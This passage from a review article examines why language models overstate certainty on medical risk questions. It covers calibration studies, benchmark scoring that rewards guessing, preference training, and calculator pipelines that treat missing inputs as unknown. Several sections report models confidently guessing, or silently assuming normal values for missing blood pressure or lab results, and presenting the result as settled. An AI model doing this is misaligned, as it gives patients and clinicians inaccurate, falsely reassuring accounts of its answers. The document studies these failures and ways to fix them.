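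"Confidence" in this study means the consistency of a model's answers. It is 100% if the model gives the same answer every time and falls as its answers vary more. The researchers count a high-risk error as dangerously overconfident if confidence is at least 80%. They tested each model with no extra information and with five kinds of added text. The last column of the table shows the average rate of dangerously overconfident errors divided by the average rate of high-risk errors.

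| Information added to the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident errors | Share of high-risk errors that were overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
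| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can read | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |

Without extra information, the models' consistency averaged 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues consider this seven-point gap far too small to serve as a filter. In every row of the table, most high-risk errors were ones that a model would usually repeat if asked again.

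The clinician's explanation made high-risk errors much rarer, as expected, since the clinician knew the answer. The remaining errors were still mostly consistent. The multi-step search report made the models more accurate than a single search did, but it also increased dangerously overconfident errors from 5.7% to 8.0%. Better information can therefore make a model more accurate on average without making its remaining mistakes easier to notice.

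Asking a different model may not expose the mistake either. When the 34 models answered without extra information, between 53% and 97% of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 questions where such errors were most common. If cardiovascular questions are similar, a patient who gets the same reassurance from three chatbots has weaker evidence than it seems.

### The same model, asked in different ways

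The largest body of evidence comes from exam questions. These resemble a risk assessment less than the other evidence does, because they supply all the necessary facts and have one right answer. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing questions from five specialties, each in three wordings. The models expressed their confidence by dividing 100 points among the four possible answers.

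| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The 12 models' average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the largest differences, at 5.4 points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. A physician could not use differences this small to decide which answers to check.

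The less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40), so comparing confidence between models would be misleading. Someone who asked both Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trusted the more confident reply would usually have trusted the less accurate model.

Five of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, were less confident on average than their accuracy justified. GPT-4o had been overconfident by 12 points in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues but was underconfident by 11 here, although it answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly in both. The two studies used different questions, but they also asked for confidence in different ways. Here the model had to divide 100 points among the possible answers, so it had to leave some for the alternatives. Changing the prompt had also moved Qwen 2.5 7B's confidence by eight points. A claim that a particular model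 is overconfident therefore means little unless the wording of the prompt is also given.

### Token probability as an alternative

Besides the confidence they state, models assign a token probability to the answer they choose, which is another measure of certainty. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compared the two measures in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025). They gave nine models 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, although their accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%.

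The AUROC of stated confidence for predicting whether an answer was right ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across models, according to the abstract (the detailed results give 0.51 to 0.70). For token probability, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. GPT-4o had the highest value on both measures, and more accurate models generally did better on both.

GPT-4o's results show what the difference would mean in practice. The model got roughly 277 of the 2,522 questions wrong. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each measure, and we can use their reported error rates to calculate how many answers a physician would have to check.

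| Measure used to select answers for checking | Answers to check | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 970 | about 205 | about 72 |
| Token probability | about 710 | about 240 | about 36 |

Token probability finds more mistakes with less checking than stated confidence does, though both rows somewhat overstate performance because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions. Stated confidence is still of some use for GPT-4o. When it was above the cut-off, 95% of the model's answers were right, compared with 79% below it. For GPT-3.5, however, checking only the answers below the cut-off would have missed 91% of the wrong ones.

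Token probability can be a poor guide to accuracy when the right answer is not among the options. After Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right answer, GPT-4o's choices had an average token probability of 88%, slightly above its stated confidence, although only 38% of those choices were the safe one. LLaMA-3's stated confidence was 97%, but its token probability averaged 28%, barely more than the 25% expected if it had no preference among four options. Its stated confidence therefore did not reflect the uncertainty in its token probabilities.

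Developers cannot always get token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because of this, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain the probabilities for GPT-5. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in free text than in a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter. A model describing a patient's heart risk might write "low", "not high" or "nothing to worry about", so the probability of the first word depends on both how the model phrases its answer and how strongly it favours a risk category.

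## Why do models overstate certainty?

GPT-4o's token probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does. The model therefore has some information about which answers are doubtful that it doesn't pass on to the reader. Researchers have looked for the causes of overstated certainty in how developers score and train models, and in the questions people ask. Most of their tests used trivia or other general questions. The tests closest to cardiovascular risk used medical scores such as CHADS₂ and the records of emergency patients with chest pain, and none asked for a ten-year risk.

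### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models, like students who lose nothing for a wrong answer, do better to guess than to leave a question blank, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the number of points a wrong answer costs. "I don't know" earns 0, and answering earns on average

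p − (1 − p) × L

If L is 0, this is just p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstention. Otherwise answering pays only when p is above L / (1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t / (1 − t). For t = 0.75 that is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, a slip.)

The 55-year-old non-smoker whose cholesterol is unknown is at low risk if his total cholesterol is below about 191 mg/dL. The table shows the average score a model would get for answering "low" if 60% of such men were below that level, and if 80% were.

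| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average points for "low", 60% chance | Average points for "low", 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so this scoring rule could lead to models that habitually guess instead of answering "I don't know".

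Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of their argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They asked four models 4,326 trivia questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

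| Model | Right / wrong / abstained | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

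This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it made the models overconfident. Testing that would require training two copies of a model under different marking rules. One result also suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. When the prompt stated the marking rule and wrong answers lost 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often, but without the safeguard all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Training may have created a tendency to guess that instructions only weaken, or the models may be unable to distinguish their doubtful answers from the rest.

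The SCORE2 benchmark for cardiovascular risk fits the pattern Kalai and colleagues describe, because it counted GPT-5's abstentions as errors. HealthBench, however, gives points for suitable hedging and for asking about missing details, so a developer who trains for a high HealthBench score has a reason to discourage some guesses.

The argument also explains a premature "low risk" rating better than a claim like "I am 95% confident". On an ordinary accuracy test, the same answer gets the same score whether the model states 95% or 60% confidence, so the test doesn't reward exaggerating the number.

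### Training on human preferences

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to answer questions well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If raters prefer answers with fewer hedges, the model learns to hedge less, whether or not the hedges were justified.

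Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) claims that instruction tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which supplied the best-known early evidence of this.

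*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored statements expressing different degrees of certainty. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, those with strengthening words such as "definitely" 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In the human comparisons, raters also tended to reject hedged answers, but they did not favour emphatic ones.

These rewards would push a model towards "Your risk is low" rather than "Your risk is definitely low", because both emphasis and hedging lower the score. Unfortunately, participants in Rathi and colleagues' study relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

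Preference training also seems to change the numerical confidence models report. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after this training. The earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. Because each comparison involved two stages of the same model, differences between models can't explain the result.

More recent work suggests that human taste is only part of the cause. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed open models through four stages: the base model, training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether each answer is right. At each stage, on 22,267 questions, the models concentrated more of their probability on a single first token. No human rater takes part in the last stage, so a dislike of hedging can't explain what happened there.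 A checker that gives credit only for right answers does, however, apply the marking rule that Kalai and colleagues criticize. (More concentrated probabilities are harmless if accuracy rises equally, but the paper reports that confident errors increased too.)

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes another proposed mechanism, "preference collapse", in which training a model towards the preferred answer takes probability away from alternatives that might also be right. Confidence in the preferred answer rises as a side effect.

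*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), however, cites a 2023 finding that after RLHF, models' token probabilities were worse calibrated but the confidence they stated in numbers was better calibrated. Patients see only the stated confidence, so this would be an improvement for them. The finding conflicts with the shift towards high confidence scores in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, unless the models were accurate enough to justify the higher scores.

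The effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before reasoning about a question. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than the other models' for picking out reliable answers. Studies that measure confidence at only one of these points could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same training harms or helps.

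It is unclear how far these results apply to heart-risk answers, because none is specific to medicine and much depends on who the raters are. Clinicians who corrected drafted notes added hedges more often than they removed them. OpenAI's physicians flag health answers that sound too confident, which should make models sound less confident, the opposite of the 2024 reward model's effect.

### Silence read as normality

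If a note doesn't mention diabetes, a model may assume that the patient doesn't have it. This is often reasonable. A cardiologist who writes a full history would normally mention diabetes, so its absence is some evidence that the patient doesn't have it. An omission is much weaker evidence in a patient's own message. People leave out their blood pressure, for example, because they don't know it or don't realize that it matters.

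MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for medical calculations, treats any input that a note does not mention as absent or normal, according to Vera Zúñiga. A model that declines to calculate a score without the troponin result can therefore be marked wrong, while one that enters zero without disclosing it can be marked correct.

Vera Zúñiga measured how much the convention worsens results on the 1,200 invented emergency cases. A language model read the notes, and then a program followed the convention.

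| Rule for missing inputs | Right category | Answered too early | Category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as normal | 91.2% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Treat as unknown, and ask if the answer could matter | 99.4% | 0% | 0.1% |

Overall accuracy fell by only about eight percentage points, because many of the unmentioned findings really were normal. But the errors affected patients who needed a higher category, and who would be falsely reassured. The notes were designed to leave the category open in half the cases, so the rates in a hospital could be quite different. On 584 published case reports, the convention gave the right category for 69% overall, but for only 22% of those that called for the HEART score.

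These figures measure the harm done by a rule in a program, but not how often a language model follows the same rule unprompted. The best evidence on that is *ClinDet-Bench*, where Watanabe and colleagues traced most of the errors in models' step-by-step answers to the models filling gaps with plausible values. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also lists calculating without a required input as one of eight types of error on MedCalc-Bench.

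Wang and colleagues show how a benchmark can hide such mistakes. For many calculations, MedCalc-Bench accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct one, so a model can be marked correct despite a faulty step. When the researchers checked the formula, inputs and arithmetic separately on a cleaned version of the benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

Models can distinguish "unknown" from "absent" when the task allows both answers. Vera Zúñiga had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, label every input as present, absent or unknown. It marked an undocumented input as absent only about once in 45 cases. This suggests that overstated certainty depends partly on the answer format, because a model that must give a single risk category can't also report that blood pressure is unknown.

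This cause explains overstated certainty about ten-year risk well. A model that assumes a systolic pressure of 130 for the 55-year-old non-smoker will calculate a risk of 2.9% and call it low, although his blood pressure is unknown and his risk could be as high as 8.6%. The cause explains much less of the underestimation in the SCORE2 benchmark, because nearly all the notes stated whether the patient smoked and the models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly.

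### More facts, firmer verdicts

A model might also wrongly judge whether it has enough information by how much it has. Under CHADS₂, knowing that a patient is 80 and has heart failure is enough to classify the patient as high risk, because each fact adds one point and two points mean high risk. Knowing that another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes is not enough, even though that is three facts, because his score could be anything from 1 to 4 depending on his age and stroke history.

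Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues tested this in *When to Stop Asking* (2026), using a controlled experiment with 15 medical scores. They showed five models pairs of incomplete cases, one determinable and one not, and asked which contained enough information. Then they added a relevant fact to the undeterminable case that still left it undeterminable. In a separate condition, they added an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The table shows how often three of the models picked the wrong case, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

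| Model | Original pair | Relevant fact added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 34.2% | 49.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.8% |

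The extra fact made every model more likely to call the open case settled, with or without reasoning. The added length can't be the reason, because without reasoning the irrelevant sentence had the opposite effect. For GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning, the bias was small enough to be due to chance. Its rise from 1.7% to 5.0% was a difference of four pairs out of 120.

Choosing between two cases is an artificial task, and a model that does it badly might still ask sensible questions in conversation. Even so, this explanation has the best experimental support on medical material of all the proposed causes. It would also explain why the two models in *CardioLens* grew more confident with every heart scan they requested. In a chat about heart risk, a man who lists his weight, diet, HDL cholesterol and exercise habits may get a more confident assessment than one who gives only his age, even though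 neither has mentioned his blood pressure.

### Words that need not match the probabilities

When a model writes "I am 90% sure", it produces the 90 like any other token, as a likely continuation of the text. Learning to predict text does not specifically train the model to match that number to the probability it assigned to its answer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes research showing that some numbers appear far more often than others in a large collection of training text, so a model may produce certain percentages more often because people often write them.

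A model can write a sentence that is too certain even when its probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a base model has to continue the phrase "his blood pressure is" and gives "normal" a probability of 70% and "high" 30%, which matches the population. It has to write one of them. If it writes "normal", the sentence doesn't show the reader that the model gave "high" a 30% probability.

Kalai and colleagues used a similar idea to derive a mathematical lower bound on errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A stranger's cholesterol level is even harder to predict, because it probably appears nowhere in the training text. The bound applies to base models, and later training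 can teach a model to say that it doesn't know.

Researchers have shown that a model's stated confidence can be far higher than its token probabilities, as LLaMA-3 8B's was when the right answer was missing. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite work by Harsha and colleagues (2023) in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality.

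This explains why stated confidence can differ from the probabilities, but not why it is usually higher. That needs another cause, such as preference training or the imitation of people who sound sure of themselves.

Models may also be more confident in an answer because they wrote it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that models trained for conversation are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Asking models to check their own answers did not help in *ClinDet-Bench*, so asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may be a poor way to test its risk estimate.

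### A question that invites a verdict

ChatGPT gave Geoffrey Fowler an F for heart health after he asked for a simple score, and it explained the limits of its evidence once he objected. The request may have caused the overstatement, but one conversation can't show how ChatGPT would have answered an open question such as "What can you tell from these data?"

RLHF can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user's beliefs, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A man who writes "I'm fit, so my risk must be low, right?" might then get a firmer "yes" than his data justify.

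If the request were the main problem, models should do better when they can gather information before answering. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let ten open models do this in an interactive test built from 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. A model starts with the patient's history and the nurse's first assessment, then orders examinations, blood tests or scans one at a time. It sees the price of each and decides when to stop and name a diagnosis, within a limit of 20 steps.

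On a sample of 400 visits, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. In 139 of the visits, the patient had a condition that needed urgent treatment, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. The models missed between 24% and 45% of these cases.

In the failed cases, the models often based the diagnosis on a single test value. Troponin can rise over several hours, so physicians repeat the test. In failed heart-attack cases, however, the models looked at about one of the three available results. They also took one negative troponin as proof that the heart was not the cause. Some then missed a blood clot in the lung or a torn aorta because they never ordered the scan that would have shown it.

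Stopping too soon explains only part of this. In 45% of the failures, the same model also failed when it received the whole record at once, so it had misread the evidence rather than gathered too little. Some of those errors were too cautious, such as calling a clear cause "undifferentiated" chest pain. Ordering more tests didn't reliably help either. Qwen3.8-27B usually stopped after about three requests and was also the cheapest. Some medical models kept ordering a test that the record didn't contain until they reached the limit.

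Four emergency physicians who tried the same task missed 34% of the urgent conditions, within the models' range, although they ordered more tests than the models did. The comparison is rough because the physicians worked from translated records in an unfamiliar system, but it suggests that the task is hard and that the models' misses don't all come from an unusual readiness to commit to an answer.

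A model that calls a patient low-risk because of an excellent LDL cholesterol, without information on smoking or blood pressure, bases its conclusion on one striking value, as the models in Wu and colleagues' study did. However, the study did not record the models' stated confidence, and diagnosing an emergency is a different task from estimating ten-year risk.

Vera Zúñiga's results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 asked the simulated clinician roughly one question per case, and only 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the category. So a strong model can ask for the information it needs when the task calls for it. Ordinary chats rarely call for questions, which may be why the clinician in Ahmadi and colleagues' study found answers that contained none.

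### Telling the causes apart

These causes can work together. For example, scoring may train a model to commit to a value, and the model may then assume a normal one when none is reported. But a different change should help with each cause.

| Proposed cause | Support so far | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards guessing | The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on training is inferred | Train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers |
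| Preference training | Experiments on training stages, not specific to medicine and partly conflicting | Train two copies, one on comparisons by raters who can see which facts are missing |
| Silence read as normality | Seen in models' reasoning on medical scores, but its share of the errors in ordinary answers is unknown | Write "blood pressure never measured" instead of leaving it out |
| More facts, firmer verdicts | A controlled experiment on medical scores | Add a relevant fact that leaves the category open |
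| Words that don't match the probabilities | Direct measurements, mostly on exam questions | Check whether token probabilities are split between "low" and "borderline" when the wording is firm |
| The request itself | Mostly anecdotes | Ask an open question instead of asking for a category |

Three of these tests need no training and would fit into one experiment. Researchers could describe the 55-year-old non-smoker without giving a blood pressure reading, in eight versions that combine three choices: leave blood pressure out or say that nobody has measured it, include his kidney function or omit it, and ask for a risk category or ask an open question. No version gives enough information to determine the category, so an unqualified "low" is premature in all eight. If the premature answers mostly disappear when the message says that nobody has measured his blood pressure, the model had been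 treating a missing reading as a normal one. If they disappear only with the open question, the request for a category is the cause.

Researchers could send the same eight messages to an open model at every stage of its training, adding a few examples to help the base model understand the task. If premature answers became more common after preference training, whatever the wording of the message, that would point to that training as a cause. It would not show whether the raters disliked hedging in general or only the useless kind. To separate the effects of raters' preferences and scoring, researchers would have to train four copies of a model, one for each combination of ordinary or better-informed raters and scoring with or without a penalty for wrong answers. Using a small model would make this affordable, but the results might not hold for the much larger models that patients use.

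## Do calculators and rules for missing data solve the problem?

Developers can remove some of these causes without retraining a model. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic so the model doesn't have to recall a formula. The software can also treat an unmentioned blood pressure as unknown instead of normal. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on scores for emergency and heart patients rather than on ten-year risk.

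### Dividing the work

In the usual design, a language model handles the text and a calculator handles the numbers. For the 55-year-old non-smoker described earlier, this takes three steps:

1. The model reads his message or medical notes and fills in a form with one field per input, such as age 55, non-smoker, systolic pressure 130 and total cholesterol 4.8 mmol/L.
2. Ordinary code puts these values into the PREVENT formula, gets 2.9%, and looks up the risk category, which is low.
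3. The model receives the result and writes the reply.

The code returns the same result every time, and a programmer can inspect and test it. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes such a system for QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Users can also change one input and see how the calculated risk changes. In the SCORE2 benchmark, recalculation by code raised every model's agreement with the cardiologists to between 0.85 and 0.90.

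Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, tested all three steps in conversation. They connected GPT-4o to eleven calculators, including the Pooled Cohort Equations, and often left a required value out of the first message so that the chatbot would have to ask for it. For requests in full sentences, GPT-4o alone gave a wrong result for 16.8% of queries, while the chatbot with calculators made no errors. For requests with medical shorthand, such as "HTN" for high blood pressure, the error rates were 18% and 2.4%.

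The calculators hardly helped with missing values. In the full-sentence test, the chatbot assumed a required value instead of asking for it in 2.0% of queries, about as often as GPT-4o did alone (2.4%). A format check ensured that every required field contained a value of the right type, but it couldn't detect whether the user had given the value or the model had invented it. If a form doesn't accept "unknown", the model may even be more likely to invent a value.

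### Real records from a heart centre

The best evidence from real medical records comes from a heart centre in Berlin. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, published in July 2026, covers 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The researchers studied three risk scores: CHA₂DS₂-VASc for stroke, HAS-BLED for bleeding, and EuroSCORE II for death after heart surgery.

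Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested in three setups. In the first, the models read the whole record and gave the score on their own. In the second, which added document retrieval, they answered a separate question about each component of the score using passages from published papers and guidelines, and code calculated the result. The third, the full pipeline, worked the same way but replaced the passages with instructions written by experts. One instruction was to infer diabetes from the latest long-term blood sugar value even if the diagnosis was missing from the letter.

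Two cardiologists independently worked out the correct scores from the same records, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows averages over the three scores and, except for the physicians, over the six models.

| Source of the score | Agreement on the risk category (Krippendorff's alpha) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Models with document retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
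| Models alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

EuroSCORE II is a percentage and the other two scores are point totals, so the error column mixes percentage points with points and is useful only for comparing the rows.

On their own, the models could add up points. Their CHA₂DS₂-VASc totals matched the components they had listed in more than 97% of cases. For EuroSCORE II, the match rate was at most 15.8% for five of the six models. PREVENT calculates ten-year risk with the same kind of formula as EuroSCORE II, so it resembles the score that models most need a calculator for.

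The models also misapplied definitions. HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic reading is above 160, but models working alone often gave it to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. Document retrieval used the same final calculation as the pipeline, so its much lower agreement must come mainly from how the models read the records. Precise instructions evidently helped the models more than published papers did.

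The physicians' result reflects routine work rather than their best possible performance. The researchers took the physicians' scores from discharge letters and team records, and suggest that busy physicians may have reused outdated ones. Only 20.1% of patients with atrial fibrillation had a HAS-BLED score. The cardiologists who set the reference, by contrast, had a form that defined every component. Even so, some of the physicians' errors mattered. Among 142 patients with a physician's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the pipeline with DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 11 who qualified for a blood thinner that their physicians had not considered necessary.

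The study provides little evidence about missing data, because the cardiologists were told to assume a normal value for any missing laboratory result. A pipeline that made the same assumption without disclosing it would count as correct. So the high agreement shows that the pipeline can reproduce an expert's score, but not that it warns anyone when the score depends on an assumption.

### Asking only what could change the answer

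Vera Zúñiga closes this gap by adding a rule for unknown inputs:

1. A language model labels each input as present, absent or unknown and quotes the words in the note that support the label. If a quotation does not appear in the note word for word, the code changes the input to unknown.
2. The code works out which categories the unknown inputs still allow. If only one is left, the software reports it.
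3. Otherwise, the code picks an unknown input that could change the category, asks the clinician about it, and repeats the second step with the answer.

If no available answer can settle the category, the software abstains.

The test did not include ten-year risk, but the same steps would work with PREVENT. If the 40-year-old non-smoker from the earlier examples has an unknown blood pressure and total cholesterol, his risk could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 9.9%, so the software requests his blood pressure. If it is 130, his risk is between 0.8% and 2.1% for every plausible cholesterol value, and the software can report "low" without requesting his cholesterol. If it is 160, the range is 1.5% to 4.2%, so the software must request his cholesterol too.

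Code that tried only the two ends of the systolic pressure range would miss the lowest risk, because PREVENT's estimate is lowest at 110 and rises on either side. The programmer must also decide whether the questions should establish the risk category or the need for a statin, because the reading of 130 establishes only the category.

On the 1,200 invented emergency cases, the software asked an average of 0.92 questions per case and reached the 99.4% accuracy mentioned earlier. Asking for every missing input gave the same accuracy but took 1.78 questions per case, nearly half of which could not have changed the category. Claude Opus 5.5 without the rule was just as accurate when the simulated clinician answered perfectly.

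The results were worse when the clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 5%.

| With an unreliable clinician | Right category | Answered too early | Category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for unknown inputs | 87.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without the rule | 83.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Missing inputs treated as normal | 88.0% | 38.7% | 8.4% |

Software that treats missing inputs as normal has the highest accuracy in this table because it seldom abstains, and the first column counts abstentions as errors. It also puts far more patients in a risk category that is too low, so a developer who compared only the first column would choose the most dangerous method.

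The "category too low" column is based on the assumption that the clinician places a patient whose category is undecided in the highest category still possible. This approach is cautious, but when information was unavailable, it put about one patient in ten in too high a category. In prevention, this could mean statins for people who don't need them.

The rule also depends on the model reading each case accurately. In the 584 published case reports, the true answer fell outside the software's range of possible answers in 5% to 7% of cases, mostly because the model had misread an input to the HEART score. The software can then report a wrong category as settled. The invented notes were easier, partly because one Claude model wrote them and another read them. A small comparison with notes written by a different model suggested that this pairing raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

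### A model trained to predict from whatever is known

A different approach is to train a language model on people whose later health is known, so that it can predict risk without a calculator. In *Adaptable Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction from Heterogeneous Data using Large Language Models*, Lübeck, Wildberger and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on written descriptions of UK Biobank participants. The resulting model, AdaCVD, answers yes or no when asked whether a person will have a major cardiovascular event within ten years, and the researchers turn the token probabilities of the two answers into a risk estimate.

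| Method | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCVD | everything available, including past diagnoses and genetic scores | 0.774 |
| AdaCVD | basic risk factors | 0.738 |
| Conventional machine learning (gradient-boosted trees) | basic risk factors | 0.738 |
| PREVENT | its own inputs | 0.727 |
| QRISK | its own inputs | 0.688 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | their own inputs | 0.660 |
| Language model without this training | basic risk factors | 0.616 |

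This comparison favours AdaCVD over the published calculators, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same population, using the same definition of an event. That definition includes heart failure and vascular dementia, so AdaCVD's percentages don't fit the American treatment thresholds, which refer to heart attack and stroke. When given only the basic risk factors, AdaCVD did no better than conventional machine learning. Its advantage is that it can read free text and doesn't need a fixed list of inputs.

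When a fact is missing, the description leaves it out. The version trained on complete descriptions ranked people noticeably less well on incomplete ones. Lübeck and colleagues therefore trained it further on descriptions with facts removed at random. This version, AdaCVD-Flex, ranked people almost as well as eleven specialized models, each trained for one fixed set of inputs.

It is less clear whether AdaCVD-Flex is well calibrated when inputs are missing. The specialized models' predictions matched the observed risks well, but each model received the inputs it was trained to use. For AdaCVD-Flex with inputs withheld, the researchers report only the AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. All eleven sets of inputs also included blood pressure and cholesterol, the values patients are most likely to leave out, so the test withheld only extras such as family history.

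Even a well-calibrated risk estimate would not show how much one patient's risk depends on a missing blood pressure reading. A developer could show this by running the model with different plausible readings and reporting the range of estimates.

### Wrong inputs and faulty code

A calculator's result looks just as precise when an input is wrong as when it is right. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write the code for 55 medical calculators and a small model, Qwen3-8B, read the notes. This system answered 86.7% of 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for a trained version of Qwen3-8B without a calculator. In 80 of the 146 wrong answers, the model had misread or missed an input.

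One of those answers concerned a 47-year-old man with chest pain, diabetes and high blood pressure. He took atorvastatin, a statin, but the model did not infer that he had high cholesterol, so it gave him a HEART score of 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so the error did no harm. If his troponin had been slightly raised instead of greatly raised, the same error would have turned a moderate score of 4 into a low score of 3, and a physician who saw only the total would have had no reason to doubt it.

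In the other 66 errors, the inputs were right but the code produced a wrong answer. One program for converting doses between steroid drugs searched for "cortisone", found it inside "hydrocortisone", applied the wrong conversion, and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Zhong and colleagues had tested each program on only eight randomly chosen examples. For a calculator such as PREVENT, code that people have written and checked thoroughly is safer.

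Software can catch some misread inputs. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system that checks units and plausibility and has the model reread suspicious values. Such a check would catch a cholesterol of 480 mmol/L, but it would not catch the model reading last year's cholesterol instead of this year's.

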